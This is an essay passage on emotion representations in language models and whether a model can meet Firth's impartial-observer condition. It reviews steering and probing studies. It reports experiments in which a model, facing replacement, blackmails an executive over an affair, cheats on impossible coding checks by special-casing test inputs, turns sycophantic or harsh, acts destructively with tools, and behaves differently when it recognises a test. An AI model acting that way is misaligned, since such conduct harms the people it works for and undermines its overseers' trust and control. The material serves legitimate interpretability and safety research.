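| 1 | Emotion concepts that affect its behaviour, learned from patterns in text | Emotions can influence what it does without being its own |
| 2 | Internal variables that affect whether it can keep working, and that redirect its actions | It can have states such as fear on its own account, for the moment |
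| 3 | The same, plus a continuing past and a stable model of itself | Its emotions can build up into a character |

Zare places current language models at level 1 and some robots that regulate their own internal state at level 2. She explains that a model can ignore a sentence about a low battery, or contradict it a few words later, but a robot can't do that to a battery that is actually flat.

Sofroniew and colleagues report a case that seems to fall in between. During a long coding session, the "desperate" vector became active when the Assistant noted that it had used 501,000 tokens of a limited budget. The limit may well have been real, but the vector could have been responding to the words about it, as it would in a story about someone running out of money. Zare suggests an experiment that could distinguish these possibilities by giving one agent a budget that really runs out and another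 only a description of one, then checking whether the real shortage changes the agent's planning in ways the description doesn't.

The emotions that most obviously make a judge partial, such as gratitude and resentment, usually depend on a past that the judge remembers as their own. Zare thinks a model can write gratefully but generally lacks a sense of obligation that lasts because someone once helped it. On her account, no current model resents Anna in the full sense, so every current model meets Firth's condition if it covers only an agent's own emotions. But a user could tell the model that Anna had insulted it in an earlier conversation. The concept of resentment might then make its verdict on her harsher, in which case the model would fail the condition on the influence reading.

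Zare also tests emotion representations against four standards that the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed for deciding whether a model represents a belief. The evidence is strongest for *use*, which requires that changing the representation changes the model's behaviour. The evidence for *coherence* is partial, and nobody has yet established *uniformity*, which would require one method of reading the representation to work across different subjects. *Accuracy* has no direct counterpart, because anger isn't true or false. The closest equivalent is whether the anger is appropriate, which is a moral question. Firth's condition contains no moral words, so applying it doesn't require answering that question.

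Zare is more demanding about what counts as a stable trait. A model can give the same acceptable answer from a settled disposition or from a habit of pleasing whoever is evaluating it, and only the disposition can be relied on when the evaluator leaves. She thinks that a model can have such a settled character only at level 3. So even if a current model gave verdicts free of particular emotions in every case anyone tried, she would not consider it dispassionate in the way that a fair-minded magistrate is.

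## Finding emotion representations inside a model

On the influence reading, a model fails Firth's condition if something that works like an emotion makes its verdict depend on who is involved. Testing for this requires a way to measure such states inside the model. Sofroniew and colleagues extracted vectors for 171 emotion words from Claude Sonnet 4.5, including "loving", "jealous", "angry", "hateful", "vengeful" and "resentful". People often feel these emotions towards one particular person, so the list includes emotions that Firth's condition concerns. If researchers suspect that a chatbot resents the driver who hit Ruth's brother, they can use the "resentful" vector to test for it.

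### From stories to emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues began by having Claude write stories of about a paragraph each. For each emotion, they asked for 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as someone finding their grandmother's engagement ring in a pawn shop, for a total of 205,200 stories. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) reprints the prompt, which told Claude never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym, and to convey the emotion through things like behaviour, bodily sensations and dialogue. Without this rule, the "jealous" vector might represent little more than the word "jealous".

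The researchers then recorded the model's activations on each story and averaged them from the 50th token onward, since the emotion may not be clear before then. Averaging over the 1,200 stories for one emotion gives a single list of numbers, *m*. Much of *m* has nothing to do with the emotion, because it also reflects the topics and the fact that the text is a short story in English. All the emotions have these features in common, so subtracting the average across all 171 emotions, *a*, mostly removes them:

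*v* = *m* − *a*

Sofroniew and colleagues found that features unrelated to emotion could still affect the readings. To reduce this, they recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, such as factual questions and their answers, and computed the principal components, which are the directions along which those activations varied most. They took enough components to account for half of the variation and removed them from every emotion vector. If the components are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, each of length 1, the cleaned vector is

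*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *p*₁)*p*₁ − (*v* · *p*₂)*p*₂ − …

The dot stands for multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, as in the calculation of a projection.

Here is the whole calculation with invented numbers, for a model with three activations and three emotions. The average of the three lists in the first column is (3, 4, 4). Suppose there is one neutral component, (0, 0, 1), perhaps because the third number depends on how formal the text is.

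| Emotion | Average over its stories | After subtracting (3, 4, 4) | After removing the neutral component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loving | (6, 0, 5) | (3, −4, 1) | (3, −4, 0) |
| Angry | (1, 5, 3) | (−2, 1, −1) | (−2, 1, 0) |
| Jealous | (2, 7, 4) | (−1, 3, 0) | (−1, 3, 0) |

Researchers compare two vectors using cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In this example, the similarity is 0.71 between "angry" and "jealous" and −0.89 between "loving" and "angry".

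Subtracting the overall average makes the vectors add up to zero, so some pairs must have negative similarity. But the subtraction doesn't determine which pairs. In Claude, joy and sadness have negative similarity while joy and excitement cluster together, which suggests that the vectors have something to do with emotion.

The procedure also averages over the people whom the characters love or hate. A story about a stolen recipe and a story about a childhood bully both contribute to the "hateful" vector, so it represents hatred in general. We can't tell from a high reading whether the model's hatred, if we can call it that, depends on whom it is directed at.

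### Checking the vectors on new text

Stories that Claude wrote to illustrate an emotion are an easy test, so Sofroniew and colleagues also ran the model on a large collection of other documents and chat transcripts. They confirmed that the vectors had high projections on passages that illustrated the corresponding emotion. They also calculated which tokens each vector makes more likely. These include "loved" and "treasure" for the "loving" vector, and "conscience", "shame" and "blamed" for the "guilty" vector.

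Sofroniew and colleagues then wrote twelve messages that each suggest an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's daughter has just taken her first steps. In another, the user has been unemployed for 18 months and has received an eviction notice. The researchers measured the activations at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The emotion vectors generally matched the messages written to suggest those emotions, so they don't depend on emotion words. But the "loving" vector was active for all twelve messages, including one about a break-in and one about a coworker who stole credit. The researchers connect this with the Assistant's tendency to reply with empathy.

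Firth allows general emotions, such as warmth towards everyone who writes in, so a high "loving" reading is poor evidence of partiality. A higher reading for Anna than for someone else in exactly her situation would be more worrying.

To check that the vectors don't respond only to surface features, the researchers varied a single number in a prompt. In one template, a user has taken some amount of Tylenol for back pain, and the readings changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous. In another, the user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. In the later layers, the "terrified" reading was higher at a dose of 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000. The user is cheerful in both versions, so the reading can't simply reflect the user's mood. The model has to combine the number with the rest of the message. But a vector that represented danger rather than fear would give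 the same result.

Another experiment tested whether the readings concern the user's message or the reply to come. It used eight messages whose emotional tone a suitable reply would not share, such as one from a user who has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. Readings at the colon before the reply correlated at 0.87 with readings on the reply itself, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. The colon is therefore a better place to look for an emotion that might affect a verdict.

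The experiment used only eight messages, and the researchers generated only the first 20 tokens of each reply. The reply to a user who had lost their job ended after an expression of sympathy and a promise of "a few thoughts". The readings predicted the tone of that opening, but the experiment didn't test whether they predict the advice that follows.

### How the emotions are arranged

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant they are, and their arousal, meaning how intense they are. Sofroniew and colleagues computed the principal components of the emotion vectors. The first accounted for about 26% of the variation and had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of valence. The second accounted for about 15% and had a correlation of 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Both correlations are based on the 45 emotion words that their list shares with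 a human study from 1977.

This is a reasonable check that the vectors contain emotional information, but Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the result surprising, and expected that much simpler models might produce a similar arrangement. Hollowell tested this in Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, by applying the same procedure to its static word vectors, before any layer had processed the text. The correlation was 0.48 for valence but only 0.18 for arousal. About two-thirds of the way through the model, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.67. Much of the information about valence therefore comes from the words alone, while most of the information about arousal is added by the network's layers.

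Neither dimension separates particular from general emotions. Ruth's and Omar's anger at the driver could be equally unpleasant and intense, even though part of Ruth's depends on the victim being her brother.

Emotions with similar meanings have very similar vectors. In Gemma, "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine similarity of 0.987, and "compassionate" and "empathetic" have 0.965. When Hollowell used an algorithm to sort the 171 vectors into ten groups, it put "angry" with "hateful", "loving" with "kind" and "grateful", "jealous" with "ashamed" and "envious", and "vengeful" with "contemptuous" and "suspicious". Some emotions changed groups when the algorithm started from a different random point, but the group around anger was fairly stable. A researcher may therefore struggle to tell whether a model represents hatred of the driver or only anger at what he did.

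### Whether other models have similar vectors

Hollowell's study is the closest replication. Hollowell used the original prompts and had the same Claude model write a new set of 205,200 stories, but extracted the vectors from Gemma instead of Claude. Hollowell read 300 of the stories and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion. This version of Gemma had no post-training, so finding the vectors in it is further evidence that they come from learning to predict text. The arrangement by valence replicated well. Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated, despite the correlation of 0.67, because it appeared as the second component only in the later layers and with the full list of emotions.

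In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller replication on Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They had each model write nine stories per emotion, then tested both models on both sets.

| Model | Study | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sofroniew and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Hollowell | 0.72 | 0.67 |
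| Apertus-8B | van der Ben and colleagues | up to 0.76 | up to 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | van der Ben and colleagues | up to 0.83 | up to 0.41 |

The figures for the last two models are slightly inflated because they come from the best-scoring layer, which differed between models. In Apertus-8B, the valence correlation was near zero in the first half of the network and rose sharply after that. In Gemma-4-E4B, with stories written by Apertus, it was high early on and had fallen almost to zero by layer 18 of 42. Anyone copying the choice of a layer two-thirds of the way through could have concluded that this model had no valence dimension. However, the overall arrangement of its vectors barely changed when the correlation fell, so the valence information was probably still present in other directions.

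*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared nine models, from 124 million to 3 billion weights, using 20 emotions. Jeong extracted emotion vectors while the models wrote emotional stories and while they read passages written by someone else. The vectors from writing separated the emotions better in all seven comparisons. In one model, the average similarity between emotion vectors was 0.36 for writing and 0.67 for reading, where lower similarity means better separation. This is encouraging for studying verdicts, since a model writes its verdict. The middle layers separated emotions best.

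Jeong found no negative similarity between opposite emotions in any model, and concluded that Anthropic's method doesn't transfer directly to small models. But Jeong's version of the method subtracts the average over neutral text instead of the average over all emotions, so whatever emotional texts have in common stays in the vectors. If neutral text averages (0, 0, 3) in the invented example, subtracting it gives (6, 0, 2) for "loving" and (1, 5, 0) for "angry", and their similarity is 0.19 instead of −0.89. The choice of baseline could therefore explain at least part of Jeong's result. Jeong also points out that these models' activations tend to crowd into a narrow range of directions, which would push all the similarities up.

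Jeong's follow-up, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), compared how twelve small models arrange 21 emotions. Across five of the more developed model families, the arrangements correlated with one another at 0.74 to 0.92. Two of these families behaved very differently in compliance tests, but their arrangements correlated at 0.81. Models can therefore represent emotions similarly and act differently, so measuring the representations can't replace testing the behaviour.

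### Other ways to find emotions

Another way to keep the topic out of an emotion vector is to compare emotional responses to the same event. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 160 everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome. They told Llama-3.2-3B to respond to each one with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust in turn. For each event, they then subtracted the average of the six responses from each response, which removes whatever the event contributes to all six.

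Wang and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network that produce these directions. Switching off the two to four most important neurons in each layer sharply reduced the emotion's projection, and switching off many more made little further difference. They combined such neurons with attention heads, which carry information between tokens, into "emotion circuits". Adjusting these circuits produced the intended emotion in 99.65% of test cases, compared with 91.22% for steering with the directions.

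These results are impressive, but they concern how a model expresses emotion. A circuit that makes a model sound angry need not make it recommend a harsher criminal sentence. The directions may also partly represent the instruction, because they come from a model that had been told which emotion to express. A simple classifier could already separate the six emotions perfectly at the first layer, before the model had done much with the text.

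Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, used neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions to find the main directions along which a model's activations varied. They then tested whether these directions also fit text written by people, including Reddit comments, Hindi short stories and old German plays. The average direction for an emotion was similar in the artificial and the human text, with cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.94. However, classifiers that used these directions correctly identified the emotion of an individual text less than half the time. The directions seem to capture what many angry texts have in common, but they are much less reliable for a single message, which is how people usually ask a moral question.

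Reichman and colleagues found emotional information spread widely across neurons and layers, whereas Wang and colleagues found that a few neurons per layer accounted for most of a model's emotional expression. These findings may be compatible, because the first study looked at how models read emotional text and the second at how a model writes it.

### How the procedure goes wrong

Emotion vectors can contain a lot of irrelevant information. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) used two small Qwen models to extract vectors for eight emotions from human-labelled Reddit comments. For each emotion, they subtracted the average of the other seven instead of the average of all eight, which gives slightly longer vectors in the same directions. The problem showed up on new comments, where the uncleaned vectors scored a comment with the relevant emotion above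 one without it only about 61% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

Removing the main components of neutral text raised this to 0.88 in the smaller model and 0.89 in the larger one. In the layers that Khan and colleagues later used, a single component accounted for more than 99% of the variation in neutral text, so something unrelated to emotion could easily dominate the readings. This step seems to have mattered less in Claude, where Sofroniew and colleagues got the same broad results without it.

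Cleaning can't remove the peculiarities of the model that wrote the stories. In both models that van der Ben and colleagues tested, the correlation with arousal was at least 0.41 when Gemma wrote the stories but at most 0.21 when Apertus did. They suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity. Claude wrote the stories for its own vectors, and Sofroniew and colleagues warn that this could favour stereotyped or explicit displays of emotion.

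Hollowell found signs of this in Gemma. Sixteen vectors for kinds of fear responded most strongly to many of the same passages, and Hollowell says they behave like "a single racing-heart detector". This could be a serious weakness when assessing a judge. The magistrate who took a defendant's hesitation for evasion may have shown no bodily signs of her dislike, so a vector built from stories about clenched fists might miss it.

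A probe may also respond to the topic of a text. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes three features in a Llama model that a probe had identified as representing emotions. The boredom feature made words like "wait" and "patience" more likely, the excitement feature "festival" and "camping", and the confusion feature "street" and "sidewalk". The features represented places and situations where people tend to be bored, excited or confused. A probe like that might wrongly indicate that the model was excited when it read about a defendant arrested at a festival.

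The exact token where a vector peaks can also mislead. Hollowell ran Gemma on 47,274 documents and found the token with the highest reading for each of the 171 vectors. For 90 of them, that token was a number, punctuation, blank space or a function word such as "the". One of the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised" came from a patent for a combustion engine. But random directions did even worse, and the passages as a whole usually suited the emotion. Readings over a whole passage are therefore safer to rely on than a single peak.

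For 36 vectors, including "humiliated" and "outraged", the peak fell on the digit in a numbered placeholder that hid someone's name. The model may attach these emotions to individuals, but Hollowell cautions that the placeholders may simply produce odd activations. Another possibility is that models gather information about emotion at such points, since Tigges and colleagues found in 2023 that models partly summarise sentiment at punctuation and names.

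*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* objects that the vectors may represent situations rather than emotions, and none of these checks rules that out. In one of the paper's examples, Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, was trying to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" reading rose during its attempts and fell once it settled on a trivial trick. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose while it presented an incorrect proof. The paper takes this as evidence that the vectors track whether the model has a way forward. But a person who wrongly believed they had finished a proof would also feel satisfied, so the example fits either interpretation.

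As a better test, the paper proposes measuring the emotion vectors in episodes where the model hid what it had done and other methods had already found features for concealment and strategic manipulation. If the emotion readings stayed flat, something outside the emotion vectors would be guiding the behaviour. Similarly, a model giving a moral verdict might favour Anna through features that none of the 171 vectors capture, so an ordinary "loving" reading wouldn't show that it had judged her impartially.

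## Testing whether the representations change what the model does

A high probe reading shows that an emotion concept is active in a model, but not that it affects what the model does. Suppose a chatbot's "angry" reading is high whenever it recommends a long prison sentence for a dangerous driver. The anger representation may be making the sentences longer. But the description of the crash could also be producing both the high reading and the long sentence, because people write angrily about terrible crashes and call for long sentences.

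The averaged word vectors in *World Properties without World Models* show how much information about emotion a description can supply by itself. They scored a Reddit comment that expressed a given emotion above one that didn't about 80% of the time. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered that rate by only about one percentage point.

Steering avoids this problem because the text stays the same. But any disturbance of the same size might change the output just as much, so careful researchers also steer with random vectors of the same length.

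### Preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues first tested whether emotion vectors affect Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated preferences. They wrote 64 activities, ranging from helpful to unsafe, and had the model choose between two at a time, covering every pair in both orders for a total of 4,032 comparisons. They used the choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

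An activity's score correlated with its "blissful" reading at 0.71 and with its "hostile" reading at −0.74. To test whether the emotions affected the choices, the researchers split the activities into two equal groups and added an emotion vector at strength 0.5 only where the model read an activity from one group. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale used in chess, an activity that had won half its comparisons with a rival would now win about 77% of them with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added.

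The researchers repeated this with 35 vectors. The effect of steering with a vector correlated at 0.85 with how well its readings had predicted preferences. This is good evidence that the original correlations were at least partly causal. It also matters where the researchers added the vector. When they added the bliss vector to one option, the model came to favour that option, much as a judge might favour a party whose story she reads with affection.

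However, preferring an activity is different from judging it right. The link between pleasant emotions and preferences may also vary between models. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* cites a similar analysis from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Emotion readings on preferred tasks correlated with arousal at 0.35 to 0.43, but with valence at between −0.14 and 0.22. Anthropic concluded that its probes tracked engagement more than pleasure.

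### Blackmail and cheating

After testing stated preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues tested behavior. In one test, the model plays Alex, an AI that handles email at a fictional company. Alex learns that another system is about to replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. The researchers check whether Alex threatens to expose him.

The researchers ran six versions of the scenario fifty times each. Versions with a higher "desperate" reading before the reply tended to produce more blackmail, and those with a higher "calm" reading tended to produce less. Steering the model with these representations showed that they affect how often it blackmails.

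Another test used programming tasks whose automatic checks no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat, known as reward hacking, for example by writing code that recognises the checks. The table gives results for one blackmail scenario and one programming task, which was to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast.

| Steering | Runs with blackmail | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
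| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" added at 0.05 | 72% | 100% |
| "Desperate" subtracted at 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" added at 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" subtracted at 0.05 | 66% | 100% |

Across all seven programming tasks, cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as "desperate" went from −0.1 to +0.1. It fell from about 65% to about 10% as "calm" increased over the same range. Unpleasantness alone doesn't explain the results, because adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common.

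The subtraction rows are especially useful. Adding desperation shows that it can change what a model does, but desperation might never reach that level in ordinary use. If subtracting desperation stops the blackmail, the amount already present was probably contributing to it.

The inference isn't quite safe, because subtracting a fixed amount can overshoot. In the earlier two-number example, the activation (2, 1) had a projection of 2 onto the "desperate" direction. Subtracting a vector of length 2.5 in that direction changes the projection to −0.5, which may represent something like the opposite of desperation. A cleaner test would set the projection to its average value on neutral text and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

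### When the text shows no emotion

On the list task, the model under "desperate" steering found that most of the checks used evenly spaced numbers. It wrote a function that looked at ten numbers and, if they were evenly spaced, used a formula to calculate the total. The function would give a wrong answer for a list whose pattern broke later. The model's reasoning read like an engineer's notes, and nothing in it sounded desperate.

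Subtracting "calm" made cheating just as common on this task, but the emotion was obvious. The model wrote in capitals, interrupted itself and asked whether it was supposed to cheat. An emotion had influenced the model in both transcripts, but someone who had only the transcripts would probably notice it only in the second and think the model was level-headed in the first. A level tone therefore doesn't show that a judge is dispassionate.

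*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* argues instead that the vector probably represents a situation in which options are running out, because if desperation were causing the cheating, more of it should have produced visibly desperate behaviour. This inference seems hasty, since people in desperate trouble often cheat quietly. But even if the paper is right about what the vector represents, the steering changed what the model did without any visible change in its tone.

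Training could make tone even less informative if it teaches a model to conceal negative emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues add that this concealment could spread to other kinds of dishonesty, and they would rather have models report emotional considerations in their reasoning. Their summary for general readers also suggests watching for spikes in desperation or panic while models are in use.

Hidden emotion may be hard to monitor. The researchers trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters expressed their emotions, hid them, or talked about something else. When a character was hiding an emotion, the classifier picked the right one out of 15 in 76% of cases, compared with about 7% for guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages it scored highest contained little recognisable emotion. It had probably learned quirks of the dialogues, so using it to certify a judge as dispassionate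 would be risky.

### Strong anger and missing nerves

Adding the "angry" vector made blackmail more common up to a strength of about 0.025 and less common beyond that. The drop was not an improvement in behavior, since at 0.1 the model told the whole company about Kyle's affair, which left it with nothing to threaten him with. Steering strongly toward anger seems to have disrupted the model's planning.

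This result bears on Goldenberg and Gross's objection that emotion representations in a model affect its output without reorganising how it thinks. The model steered towards anger dropped one plan and adopted another that worked against its own goal, rather than just making the same threat in ruder words. But any large enough disturbance might ruin a model's planning, so it would help to know whether random vectors of the same strength have the same effect.

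Other models also respond unevenly. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B along valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control) and found that effects on behaviour didn't simply grow with the strength of the emotion. When the model worked as an agent that plans, decides and acts over many steps, small emotional biases accumulated and substantially changed the outcome. Similarly, a judge who is slightly too suspicious of each witness in a long case can end up with a badly distorted picture of what happened.

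Reducing an emotion can also make behavior worse. When Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the "nervous" vector, the model blackmailed more often. Without steering, it usually showed some ethical concern even when it went on to blackmail Kyle. With the vector subtracted, it was confident and had few reservations. In one run it called the blackmail "ethically justified", arguing in part that saving marriages from infidelity has moral value.

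This is the closest these experiments come to changing a moral judgement, since the model changed its account of what was right as well as its behaviour. It also counts against the broad reading of dispassion as an ideal for models. A judge who is uneasy about ruining someone's life may look harder for reasons not to. Firth's condition allows that unease as long as the judge would feel it about anyone in the same position.

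### Why calm is not dispassion

Experiments on sycophancy show why a model steered towards calm would not necessarily be a dispassionate judge, even though adding "calm" stopped the blackmail and the cheating on the list task.

Sofroniew and colleagues scored the model for sycophancy and needless harshness in conversations where a user makes a doubtful claim or pushes back on an answer. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" representation made the model more sycophantic. Subtracting any of these made it less sycophantic but harsher. Adding "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made it harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy.

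In one conversation, a user believed their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the model politely explained coincidence and selective memory, and suggested sealing a dated painting in front of a witness. With "loving" added at 0.1, it called the paintings "a profound gift". With "loving" subtracted, it raised much the same doubts as the unsteered model, but more bluntly. With "calm" subtracted, it swore at the user and told them they were having a breakdown.

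Calm is therefore also an emotion vector with its own bias. In Claude, it reduces cheating under pressure but makes the model more likely to agree with the user. Developers can't fix this just by turning calm down, because the model then becomes harsh. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest aiming for the honest but warm disagreement of a trusted adviser, or training models so that warmth no longer comes with sycophancy.

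Calm had a worse effect in Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of its system card, describes experiments on reckless actions, in which the model uses its tools destructively. Adding the "peaceful" or "relaxed" representation made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while adding frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Readings for positive emotions were also elevated just before destructive actions when no steering was applied.

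These results are compatible with those from Sonnet 4.5. Alex faces a deadline and a threat, so the danger is panic. A model about to delete the wrong files needs to stop and check, which a relaxed model may not do. Vectors for traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" also made Mythos Preview deliberate more. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* points out that paranoia is an emotion and perfectionism isn't, and suggests that both put the model into a situation that calls for care. If so, developers who want a careful judge might do better to steer for care directly.

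Calm may also bias different model families in different ways. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, steered Llama 3.1-8B and measured how often it agreed with a user's stated political opinion. Lowering arousal reduced agreement from 78% to 61%, and raising it increased agreement to 84%. Calm is a low-arousal emotion, so Claude's results would have suggested that lowering arousal increases agreement. But calm is also pleasant, and changing valence had inconsistent effects in Llama. Lowering valence cut agreement on political questions to 47%, but on questions about language research, moving valence in either direction reduced agreement.

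Firth's condition doesn't limit how strong an emotion is, so calm would be the wrong thing to measure even if it had no side effects. Reducing the intensity of a model's emotions might also reduce its fondness for a particular person, but none of these experiments tested for that.

### Moral judgements under induced emotion

Blackmail and cheating are conduct, and people can behave badly even when they judge well. To apply Firth's condition, we need to know whether emotion changes a model's moral verdicts.

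*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Saim and Jiang took 4,678 disputed situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. GPT-5.1 rewrote each situation twice, once with a positive emotion and once with a negative one, so that buying a puppy from a breeder became buying it while "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models then rated how acceptable each version was from 1 to 7.

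Saim and Jiang also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of four with a known right answer. For instance, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. They applied the same emotion to all four claims in a group, then counted how often the unreasonable claims received higher ratings than the reasonable ones.

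| Rater | Average shift, positive emotion | Average shift, negative emotion | Groups in the wrong order (positive, negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18%, 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11%, 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7%, 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4%, 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3%, 4% |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 | Not measured |

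The shifts are large in the smaller models and slight in the strongest ones. Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't show the pattern found in models, but their human sample was only four people, who rated 100 situations each. With negative emotions, one person's average rating fell by 0.26 and another's rose by 0.85. GPT-5.1's average shifts were about as large as the human ones, but its ratings fell with negative emotions, while the human average rose.

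None of this shows that a model lacks dispassion, because the emotion belongs to the person whose conduct the model is judging. Firth's observer would know about that person's remorse and might reasonably react to it. Remorse made the models more lenient, as it often does with people, and relief could make them stricter, perhaps because it suggests that the person expected to be caught. The reversals in the second set are harder to justify, because even if joy reveals something about a person's character, it doesn't make cheating on a boyfriend a better reason than an anniversary to expect dinner.

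In *Outraged AI* (2025), the emotion was meant to be the judge's own. Models played an observer in a game where one player divides points with another. Over 60 rounds, the observer reported its emotions and could give up 0 to 9 points, depending on the round, to punish an unfair division. Saim and Jiang cite the study as causal evidence that models put emotion ahead of their own losses when they punish. But the reports show only what emotions the models expressed. Also, an observer who has no stake in the division but is outraged by its unfairness is much like Omar, the stranger angry about reckless driving, and Firth's condition allows that kind of outrage.

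Sofroniew and colleagues took probe readings from a model while it made a moral assessment. A user had asked for ways to keep young, low-income players spending on a game with gambling-like features. The "angry" reading stayed high while the model worked out who would be harmed, and was somewhat lower once it refused. The anger fits the judgement well, but the evidence is only a probe reading from a single conversation. The model might have refused just as firmly with the anger representation removed.

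No study seems to have steered a model with emotion vectors while it judged moral cases. Researchers could give a model the case of the driver who broke the cyclist's leg, add or subtract the "angry" vector at several strengths, and record the prison sentence it recommends at each. If subtracting the vector reduced the sentence from two years to one, anger would be influencing the verdict. To find out whether the anger was particular, they would also have to change who the victim was.

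Such a study would need to compare vectors for different emotions as well as random vectors. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) built vectors for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and utilitarianism, which judges it by its effects on welfare. The two vectors turned out to be interchangeable. A researcher who had tried only the utilitarian vector might have credited utilitarianism with an effect that the Kantian vector would also have produced. Likewise, if the "sad" vector lengthened the driver's sentence as much as the "angry" vector did, it would be misleading to attribute the longer sentence to anger.

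Later system cards don't show whether emotion representations affect a model's moral verdicts. In its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that repeated failure at a task made the model's "desperate" reading grow, and that the reading dropped when the model cheated. Emotion probes also suggested that the model represents its own circumstances less negatively than earlier models did, but they showed strong negative emotion when users were in distress. In *Fable and Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes readings from a later model, Mythos 5, that showed more joy and less fear when a question began by saying that it came from Anthropic's model welfare team. All of these readings concern how a model represents its own situation or a user's.

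### How far steering can be trusted

Steering may put a model into states that it would never reach by itself. If a model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, a typical activation extends only about 1/64 of its length, or 0.016, along a random direction, and steering at a strength of 0.05 adds about three times that. An emotional conversation may well produce high readings too, but they rise and fall with the text, whereas the researchers steered throughout the blackmail test. They may therefore have overestimated how much desperation matters in ordinary use.

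Strong steering can also damage the model. Jeong steered nine small models, and an independent classifier detected the intended change of emotion in 37 of 40 cases. But the text often became incoherent as the strength increased. One small Gemma model repeated the word "contentment", and Qwen models switched to Chinese. Steering at a strength of 0.05 led Claude to blackmail 72% of the time. At that strength, text from a small Llama model was 125 times as unpredictable, by a standard measure, as at 0.005. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's output became strange above a strength of roughly 0.1, although those vectors were for awareness of being tested. If a steered model could barely write a sentence, we would learn little about its judgement from a change in its verdict.

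Even when the text stays coherent, steering may work through the model's choice of words. Sun, Yan and colleagues found that raising arousal made Llama refuse fewer harmful requests, while random directions had almost no effect. They traced much of this effect to a few words, such as "I can't", which appeared in about 77% of the refusals and none of the compliant answers. When they stopped the model from adjusting the probabilities of 21 such tokens as it wrote, refusals fell from 86.5% to 26% without any steering. Doing the same to 21 random tokens made no difference. An emotion vector might similarly change a verdict by making "no" or "sorry" more likely, without affecting how the model weighs the case.

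The driver would serve the extra year either way, but the remedy might differ. If the effect disappeared when the model had to answer with a number of months instead of yes or no, changing the form of the question would be enough. The preference experiment is less open to this explanation, because the researchers added the vectors where the model read an activity, and the model then answered only "A" or "B".

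A model may also behave differently because it identifies a scenario as a possible test. Sofroniew and colleagues ran the blackmail scenario on an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the released version recognised such scenarios as tests so often that it did not blackmail anyone. Weakening Mythos Preview's representations of being tested made it moderately more likely to misbehave. Desperation might therefore increase blackmail partly by making the model less likely to detect that the scenario is fictional. Moral dilemmas are common test questions, so the same problem could affect experiments on verdicts.

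Finally, the blackmail result comes from one unreleased version of one model. Experiments on other models confirm that emotion vectors can change tone, refusals and agreement with users, but the direction of the effect varies, as the results for calm and low arousal show. So testing whether anger makes a particular chatbot judge more harshly requires steering that chatbot.

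## Testing whether the emotion attaches to a particular individual

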